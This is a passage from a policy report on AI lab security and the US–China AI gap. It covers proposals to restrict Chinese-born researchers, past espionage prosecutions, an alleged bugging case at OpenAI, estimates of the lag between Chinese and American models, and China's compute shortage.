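The limits may keep some know-how in China, but they also have drawbacks for Chinese labs. Researchers who can't easily attend conferences abroad miss conversations with American colleagues that bring some ideas to China. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious young people may now feel they must choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Some who leave will work for American labs.

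## Should US labs restrict Chinese-born researchers?

Most of the leading Chinese researchers who settled in the United States have stayed, and US labs rely heavily on them. Some advocates of tighter security see this reliance as a weakness, because a foreign intelligence service can more easily pressure people with ties to its country.

The debate often confuses nationality, birthplace and ethnicity. Nationality is the citizenship a person holds, which can change, while birthplace is fixed and ethnicity is a matter of descent. A Chinese citizen on a work visa, an American citizen born in Shanghai and a Californian with Chinese grandparents have different legal rights, and Beijing has different ways of influencing each of them.

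### The case for restriction

In January 2026, Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten other Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from the government's national laboratories. They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, a federal program to build an AI and supercomputing platform for science. Their request did not cover AI companies. According to MeriTalk, they noted that 3,200 Chinese nationals had received approval for access to the laboratories in fiscal year 2024. That figure excludes green-card holders, whom the senators also considered part of the problem if they were still Chinese citizens.

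They argued that even researchers with no links to Beijing "can be compelled in one way or another by the regime" to hand over what they learned. According to The Washington Times (2026), they also argued that more people were arriving than the department's counterintelligence staff could vet, and that vetting might not reveal who belonged to the Chinese Communist Party, which has 98 million members.

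Chinese law supports the first argument. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's rights, but a researcher who refused could hardly rely on a Chinese court to protect them. Officials can also threaten a parent's pension or a brother's job without needing a statute.

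Each of these arguments applies to a different group, and none depends on ethnicity. The intelligence law binds citizens, and China doesn't recognize dual nationality, so a researcher who becomes an American loses Chinese citizenship under Chinese law. Pressure through relatives depends on where the family lives, so it can reach an American citizen whose parents are in Wuhan but may not reach a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated. Vetting is difficult whenever the records are in China, including for an American who worked in Beijing for ten years.

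The senators also argued that Chinese researchers can be compelled, but that does not support their conclusion that these researchers "will turn everything they know over to the CCP". Thousands of Chinese nationals have worked at the laboratories, and the public record contains far fewer spies. MeriTalk cites a private intelligence report that found 162 Chinese nationals who had worked at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and returned to Chinese institutions between 1987 and 2021, or fewer than five a year. Returning to China is not espionage, though a weapons laboratory has good reason to care where its former staff work.

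### A former insider's 90 percent

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, went further in October 2026, saying he was 90 percent sure that Chinese spies were working at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Malayalam-language Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). He apparently said this on the PBD Podcast, an American interview show. Coxon had worked on model training at both companies. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were moving too fast and "gambling with our lives".

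His time inside both companies makes the claim somewhat more credible. But researchers who train models don't normally see the results of security investigations, so his figure is probably a judgment about how attractive and exposed the labs are to spies. That judgment is reasonable, but it is weak evidence that any particular spy exists.

Even if Coxon is right, his estimate says very little about any one employee. Suppose the two companies have *N* employees and each has the same small chance *p* of being a spy, independently of the others. A 90 percent chance of at least one spy means:

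$$1-(1-p)^N = 0.9, \qquad p \approx \frac{2.3}{N}$$

With 5,000 employees, *p* is about one in 2,200. If 1,000 of them were born in China and only they could be spies, *p* would be about one in 430. So someone who accepts Coxon's estimate should still expect more than 99 percent of the Chinese-born staff to be innocent.

### What happened under the China Initiative

From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft that benefited China.

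Some of its cases were strong. Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to get jet engine technology from a Chinese-born GE Aviation engineer after arranging for him to give a talk in Nanjing. The engineer later cooperated with the FBI, which lured Xu to Belgium. A jury convicted Xu in 2021, and he received a 20-year sentence. The case supports the senators' view that Beijing targets Chinese-born employees. It is also a reason not to alienate those employees, because the engineer's cooperation helped the FBI catch Xu.

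Over time, prosecutors turned to academics who had not disclosed Chinese posts or funding on their grant forms. In 2021, MIT Technology Review compiled a database of 77 cases and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. The rest were not necessarily innocent, since many cases were still open and some defendants were out of reach in China. But only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both espionage and trade secret theft.

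Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen who researched nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go to trial under the China Initiative. The FBI had suspected him of spying, but in February 2020 prosecutors charged him only with fraud and false statements, for allegedly hiding a part-time post in Beijing while he worked on NASA grants. His trial ended in a hung jury in June 2021. That September the judge acquitted him on every count, finding that no rational jury could conclude that he had intended to defraud NASA. The university had already fired him, but later reinstated him.

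A ban on Chinese nationals would not have covered Hu, a Canadian, or Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American at Los Alamos whom investigators suspected of passing nuclear secrets to China. Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before prosecutors dropped 58 of 59 charges in 2000 and the judge apologized to him. Both men came under suspicion for reasons that a careful nationality rule would have excluded, so critics doubt that officials would apply one carefully.

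Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who ended the China Initiative, said he had found no prosecutions based on bias. But he thought the program had fed a harmful perception that the Justice Department treated people with ties to China differently. The FBI says of its own work that "the adversary is not the Chinese people", according to MeriTalk.

### Losing the people who would have stayed

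Suspicion can drive researchers away even without a ban. For a 2023 paper in *PNAS*, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities. They found that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had won federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for more. Many who had considered leaving may never do so, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond. The respondents were professors, not employees of AI companies, but the labs recruit many of their students.

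The best-known case against restricting Chinese-born researchers is that of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government accused him of communist sympathies and took away his security clearance. It kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile program. He is only one example, and China would have built missiles without him, but probably later.

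Excluding Chinese-born researchers could do US AI labs great harm, because many of their top researchers took their first degree in China. The labs would lose these researchers' work, and Chinese companies would gain experienced staff, whom they have so far struggled to hire. The researchers would also remember what had worked in American labs and could lawfully use most of that knowledge. A ban could therefore cause a larger leak than the spying it prevented.

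This objection is much weaker against a narrow rule. If a lab closed only a few dozen jobs to some employees, most people would have no reason to leave.

### The arrest at OpenAI

In October 2026 the case of a Saudi man revived the argument. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on September 30 in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer, near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

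Prosecutors charged the Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI with one crime, intercepting oral communications, but senior officials presented the arrest as a case of foreign threats and stolen technology. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, took the FBI's speed and publicity as a sign of how high the stakes had become for the government and the labs. By October 18 the arrest had revived fears that US technology companies were hiring spies, according to a headline listed in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026).

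Prosecutors described close ties between Alfozan and the Saudi state. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that a member of the royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI initiative, and that he had replied he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had a one-way ticket home for October 12, and after his arrest a Saudi military official allegedly paid for his family's flight. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

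The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover Alfozan's bail, whatever the amount, which the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, called "a blank check". Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, but on November 24 he agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over. They had found dozens of recordings from inside OpenAI on his computer, many of them possibly containing trade secrets.

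Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that the government has asked the court to put him back in custody, and that a hearing on the request was due on December 3.

The Alfozan case is a poor argument for restricting Chinese-born staff, because such a rule would not have applied to him. If the allegations are true, they support a different concern, that a foreign state can court a lab's existing employees. OpenAI caught him by finding the device and checking who had been near the room, which did not require knowing his nationality.

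### Rules that already depend on nationality

US export law already treats some foreign employees differently. Under Commerce Department rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A conversation or a look at a drawing can count as a release. If sending the technology to China would require a license, so does showing it to a Chinese citizen on a work visa in San Francisco. Employers must state on petitions for common work visas, including the H-1B, whether the job will need such a license.

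The rule goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, not birthplace, so a Chinese-born Canadian such as Hu counts as Canadian. It does not cover engineers with green cards or American citizens, including those born in China.

Deemed export rules have had limited effect in AI labs because they apply only to technology on the control lists and exempt published research. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its list, but it dropped that rule in May, before companies had to comply. When it tightened chip controls in October 2023, it exempted deemed exports from the new requirements, probably because American chip designers employ so many foreign engineers. Congress or the department could control training methods, but officials would first have to define the methods labs keep secret precisely enough to list them.

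A lab that refused to hire anyone born in China would probably be breaking the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. A separate immigration law protects citizens, refugees and many green-card holders from rejection over their citizenship status. Both laws have exceptions for some national security work, but a company can't create an exception by calling its own work sensitive. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees by wrongly claiming that export law required it, but the department dropped the case in 2025.

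### How many innocent people would a screen flag?

Spies are rare, so even a good screen mostly flags innocent people. The share of flagged people who really are spies is:

$$P(\text{spy} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of spies in the group. The screen flags a share *s* of the spies and mistakenly flags a share *f* of everyone else.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of them born in China. Three employees work for Chinese intelligence, and two of those three were born in China. The screen flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of innocent employees. Two of the three spies are among the 300 employees with access to the most valuable secrets.

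| Policy | Spies caught or excluded, on average | Innocent people flagged or excluded | Innocent people per spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude everyone born in China | 2 | 998 | 499 |
| Screen all 5,000 employees | 2.4 | 250 | 104 |
| Screen the 1,000 born in China | 1.6 | 50 | 31 |
| Screen the 300 with the most access | 1.6 | 15 | 9 |

A flagged person in the third row has only about a 3 percent chance of being a spy, but screening only the Chinese-born staff is three times as efficient as screening everyone, because the example gives them a higher rate of spies. This is the best statistical argument for singling them out. However, this screen can never catch the third spy, who was born outside China, and an intelligence service that knew the rule would look for more recruits born elsewhere.

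The result depends on the number of spies, which nobody outside the intelligence services knows, and perhaps nobody inside them either. With 20 spies among the 1,000, the same screen would flag only about three innocent people for each spy it caught. The error rates are just as uncertain, because a lab has no group of known spies to test its screen on. The advantage in the last row comes partly from my assumption that spies tend to seek the best jobs, which is likely but not certain.

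Screening could still be worthwhile in this example, depending on what happens to the people it flags. If a lab quietly checks whether they have copied unusual files, catching someone who might take a model's weights is worth 31 needless checks. If it suspends or reports them, it puts dozens of people through something like what happened to Hu. A second check would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, it would reduce the 50 innocent people flagged in the third row to two or three and still catch one spy on average. But real checks are rarely independent, because family in China or a trip to Shanghai can set off both.

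### Vetting by role

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel take a position between exclusion and doing nothing. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), they argue that labs can keep recruiting the world's best researchers and still protect national security if they match personnel checks to the risk.

A lab could start by listing the secrets whose loss would do the most damage, such as the weights of an unreleased model or a complete training recipe, and then work out which jobs need access to them. Everyone in those jobs would go through the same checks, regardless of nationality. The lab would confirm their work history, ask about outside jobs and shareholdings, and require them to report approaches from foreign officials or recruiters. It would repeat the checks, since intelligence services often recruit people who already have the job.

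Such checks would have had a fair chance of catching Linwei Ding, who hid from Google that he had become chief technology officer of another company and later that he had started his own. Background checks at hiring would probably have missed him, because he had done nothing wrong yet. Labs would have reason to give employees with family in China someone to call if an official visited their parents, but those family ties would not be a reason to refuse them the job.

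Role-based vetting has limits too. Companies cannot search intelligence files, so they would need the government's help to vet someone who has lived mostly in China. Asking about relatives abroad can also become evidence of discrimination if a company uses the answers to decide whom to hire. Even thorough government vetting can fail. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI were American-born, had passed their agencies' checks, and sold secrets to Moscow for years.

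The case for restricting access by nationality is strongest for the few people who could copy the weights of a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The US government generally requires a security clearance for access to similarly serious secrets, and normally only citizens, including those born in China, are eligible for one.

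## How large is the US lead, and how do followers close it without leaks?

How much US labs could gain from better security depends on how far ahead they are and how close Chinese labs would have stayed without leaks. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about two to eight months behind the best American ones. Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a rough stand-in for comparing the two countries because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

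### How researchers measure the gap

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newer Fable 5.2 scored 368.

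The measured lag depends on the start and end dates used. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day every day. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's interface on October 23. Counting to that date gives a lag of 52 days.

US government estimates of the lag are longer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cyberattack skills.

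CAISI uses a statistical method called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. Models that took partly different tests can then share a scale. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so the chance of success is:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(d-a)/400}}$$

Here *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty. A model solves a task whose difficulty equals its ability half the time, and a model 400 points stronger solves the same task 91 percent of the time.

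On Epoch AI's own combined index, the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch's page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open model in cybersecurity in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills.

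| Who measured | When in 2026 | Model and skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, general | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models since January, general | 4 months |
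| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | About 8 months |

### The gap since 2023

Tests that separated models in 2023 are too easy now, so SemiAnalysis, a research firm, used different tests for each period and set the best result on each test to 100. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2, then a leading open model, averaged 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models closed that gap only in July 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 nearly equaled GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5.

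In Raschka's series, which begins in May 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Raschka and SemiAnalysis disagree about the Llama model. GPT-4o came out 71 days before it, in May 2024, but on SemiAnalysis's tests no open model matched GPT-4o until December.

Estimates that use the same method over time show no steady trend. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months in 2025 to four in 2026. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between April and July 2026, though the two figures are for different companies' models. UK AISI's range for cyber skills was six to ten months through most of 2025, then narrowed. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the gap smallest around the release of R1, when Raschka's series shows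 one of its longer lags. All of these estimates suggest that followers have stayed between a few months and most of a year behind since 2024.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests matters most. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 range from near parity to about half the American score:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
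| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing problems in open-source code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Building attacks from known software flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

Every strong model scores near the maximum on the first two tests, so the scores can't reveal a lead. An index that weights such tests heavily will make the gap look small.

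Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, either deliberately or by accident when the questions and answers have spread across the web. PortBench is not public, so nobody could have trained on it. Z.AI said GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern, with open models eight to ten months behind on eight private benchmarks but only four to six months behind on nine public ones. US labs have the same incentive to tune, so the difference suggests that open-weight developers do it more or gain more from it. Tuning isn't the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 also did badly on ExploitBench, which is public.

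Chinese companies also have different strengths. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot unveiled K3. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall in the assessment, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models. On Raschka's general scale, K3 was only about three months behind.

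A lag in months is also a poor measure of distance when the leaders speed up. On Raschka's scale, the best closed model gained at most about 14 points between early June and early September 2026, and about 31 points in the next three months. A three-month lag was therefore at least twice as large in points in December as in September. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro launched at 55 points on a second Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

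### Models the public can't use

All the figures based on release dates leave out models that a lab has finished but not released. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If US labs hold a finished model back for *h*<sub>US</sub> months and Chinese labs for *h*<sub>CN</sub>, then:

$$\text{true gap} = \text{public gap} + h_{US} - h_{CN}$$

If US labs waited four months to release a finished model and Chinese labs waited one, a three-month gap between public releases would be a true gap of six months. Outsiders rarely know either delay, but US labs probably wait longer because they have the most dangerous models and test them before release.

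Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected users could query, scored 57.2 on ExploitBench in CAISI's July tests. GPT-5.5, the better of the two US models that anyone could use, scored 40.7. Comparing only public models would have missed nearly half of the US lead over GLM-5.2 in hacking. For military purposes, the relevant lead includes restricted models, because an adversary that can't get such a model lawfully has to build its equivalent. For most companies, the lead in public models matters more.

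### Catching up without a leak

Followers have always had easier ways to learn than leaders, and in AI many of these don't require stolen files, fake accounts or former employees of US labs.

Researchers publish a great deal. Besides the transformer, Chinese and American labs alike build on published scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing power. Epoch AI argues that most of the important innovations came from companies with the most computing power, since finding out whether an idea works at scale takes large experiments. But labs with less have contributed too. DeepSeek's GRPO, for example, is a method of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt at a problem against a group of other attempts at it:

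$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward, *r̄*, from the attempt's reward, *r*<sub>i</sub>, and dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. Older methods trained a second network to predict how well an attempt should do. GRPO doesn't need that network, which saves memory and computing power.

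Open-weight models let a newcomer skip pretraining, because any lab can download models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen and study them or train them further. A Chinese start-up can now start from a stronger Chinese model, so it needs American ones less than it did in 2023.

Knowing that something works also helps followers. If a lab gives an expensive idea a 20 percent chance of success, it should fund the work only if success would be worth at least five times the cost. Once a rival releases a product that does the same thing, the lab might raise its estimate to 80 percent, and success would need to be worth only 1.25 times the cost. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

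A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how to train one, and several labs had their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that o1 took ten times as many. R1 isn't a clear example of catching up lawfully, because OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, though DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher model.

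A follower also needs people who can turn a hint into a working system. China now trains many such people, as DeepSeek's staff shows.

Repeating a known result also gets cheaper with time. At the halving rate that RAND cites, a result that cost $100 million would cost about $50 million eight months later and $25 million after sixteen, even with the same chips. The follower also avoids repeating the leader's failed experiments, if it can tell from the outside which approach the leader took.

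### China's shortage of computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 percent in China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centers, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

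Huawei doesn't publish these numbers, so Cottier and Bye used satellite images. They used the number, type and size of the cooling units on each building's roof to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could draw. Three of the four buildings with dense cooling appeared to be running, since one image showed vapor over a tower and another showed blurred fans. The researchers then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings held. Their estimate was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

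Their range is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 by early 2028, so it will probably still be far behind Colossus 2.

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is weaker. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

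But many Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips abroad, so Huawei's sites are a poor measure of the computing power they can use. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, cites an estimate from the South China Morning Post that Chinese users had remote access to about a million H100-equivalents in foreign clouds in 2026, about twelve times the computing power of Horinger. The estimate projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it came out in October, before the US rule requiring licenses for much of this renting, so the 2027 figure is now doubtful.

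### How a tenfold shortage can produce a short lag

Epoch AI doubts that labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing budget can fully make up the difference. Inventing new methods gives these labs no advantage, since richer labs have strong researchers too. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps most, perhaps cutting the computing power they need several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

Still, a tenfold shortage doesn't mean that the follower is many years behind, because AI moves so fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Better methods add a saving of about 2.8-fold a year, at the rate RAND cites. Suppose a follower's budget grows as fast as everyone else's and it learns new methods as they spread. Its effective computing power then grows 4.1 × 2.8, or about 11.6-fold, each year. If the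 leader has *R* times as much, the follower matches the leader's present model after *t* years:

$$11.6^{\,t} = R, \qquad t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln 11.6}$$

For *R* = 10, this gives 0.94 years, or about eleven months. Doubling the leader's advantage to twentyfold adds only another three and a half months. Because only the ratio matters in the formula, the lag can stay constant while the number of chips separating the two countries keeps growing. Epoch AI guesses that the ratio has changed little so far and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either.

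The calculation is crude because it uses averages from past years and treats a company's total computing budget as if it all went into training one model. US labs use much of their computing power to serve customers and run experiments, so the ratio for a single training run is probably smaller than ten. A Chinese lab that puts a larger share of its chips into one model can keep its training runs closer in size to American ones, but it can then run fewer experiments and serve fewer users.

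The formula can be run in reverse to estimate how much of a follower's computing disadvantage its lag accounts for. An eight-month lag corresponds to about a fivefold disadvantage, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need only a further twofold saving from distillation, sharper focus or other sources. A three-month lag corresponds to less than a twofold disadvantage, so those sources would have to supply more than a fivefold saving. How much distillation or theft could have contributed therefore depends heavily on which measure of the lag is right.

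Several things could widen the gap. American companies are building data centers faster than Chinese ones can, and US labs can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. Tang Jie of Z.AI has said that the gap may be widening, according to Epoch AI. Ahmed reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that chip controls and tighter limits on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. Nathan Lambert writes in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed labs might also pull ahead by continually training their models on user feedback, which developers don't get from models that people download and run themselves.

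### What Americans take from Chinese models

US labs can learn from the weights and methods that Chinese labs publish. Besides GRPO, Epoch AI singles out as good research DeepSeek's MLA, which compresses what a model must remember about earlier text. Outsiders can't tell how much of this OpenAI or Anthropic has adopted. The leaders do benefit, though probably less than the followers.

American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. In a joint report from November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models were already widely used in the US economy, though much of this use was hard to track. It attributed their popularity to cost, near-frontier performance and the freedom to adapt them, and concluded that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance. Raschka's figures support the conclusion about performance. On December 3, the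 best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro. Moonshot charges half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5, according to Willison.

Hugging Face, the American site where most developers download open models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards stopped US models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI turned off some of these safeguards in the American models before it compared capabilities, so for defenders who can't turn them off, the gap in cyber skills may be much smaller than in CAISI's tests, or even reversed.

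The committee compares this to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid to remove. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers doesn't depend on the supplier in the same way, and can usually switch models more easily than a carrier can replace its equipment. The committee also warns that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Running them on American servers doesn't remove that risk.

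## Was a secured US lead ever attainable?

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones. Most plans that rely on an American lead in AI need a longer one, and all need one that theft and copying won't quickly erase.

### What the lead is for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for tighter lab security in June 2024, in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought labs might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, as early as 2027. He wanted them to protect the weights of those future models and, more urgently, the algorithmic secrets they were already working out. Otherwise, he predicted, the labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

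Aschenbrenner wanted the lead mainly for the time it would give. A country one or two years ahead could pause to solve safety problems, for instance by taking six extra months to make superhuman systems do what their makers intend. With a lead of only one or two months, he expected "a breakneck international arms race" and no time for caution. He also thought a few months' lead in superhuman AI could bring a decisive military advantage.

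Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the entente strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and deny chips to its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support it, until its rivals were better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei wrote that the advantage could be "even just a temporary one" but did not say how long it would last. Tegmark (2024) quotes the passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* to attack it.

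Amodei and Anthropic have since been more specific. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a May policy paper, put the attainable lead at 12 to 24 months. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that labs slow down, and said that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But according to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they lead.

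| Who | What the lead is for | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Time for safety work, military advantage | One to two years |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Military superiority, then a bargain with rivals | Not stated, may be temporary |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Setting the rules for AI, leverage over Beijing | 12 to 24 months |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Room to slow down and work on safety | A year or two |

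### Four conditions

A secured lead has to meet four conditions:

- The United States is ahead.
- Its lead rests on something it can guard.
- The guard holds against a state.
- The lead lasts long enough to use.

The United States is ahead, but not by as much as most of these plans need. The rough formula that links a follower's lag in years, *t*, to the leader's advantage in computing power, *R*, gives an idea of the difference:

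$$11.6^{\,t} = R$$

By the formula, a 12-month lag requires the United States to have about 12 times as much computing power as China, and a 24-month lag requires about 135 times as much. Anthropic cites a study that expects the United States to have about 11 times as much as China's AI sector if it tightens its controls. That would give a lag of just under 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range, and only if Chinese labs save nothing by copying.

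Chips are the easiest part of the lead to guard. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Model weights are harder to guard, and methods are the hardest because researchers carry them in their heads.

Neither the chips nor the weights are guarded well enough to stop a determined state. Smuggled chips help only the people who hold them. In one case that Anthropic cites, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If smuggling gave Chinese labs 10% more computing power, their lag would shrink by about two weeks by the formula. By contrast, a thief who copies a weight file once has the whole model.

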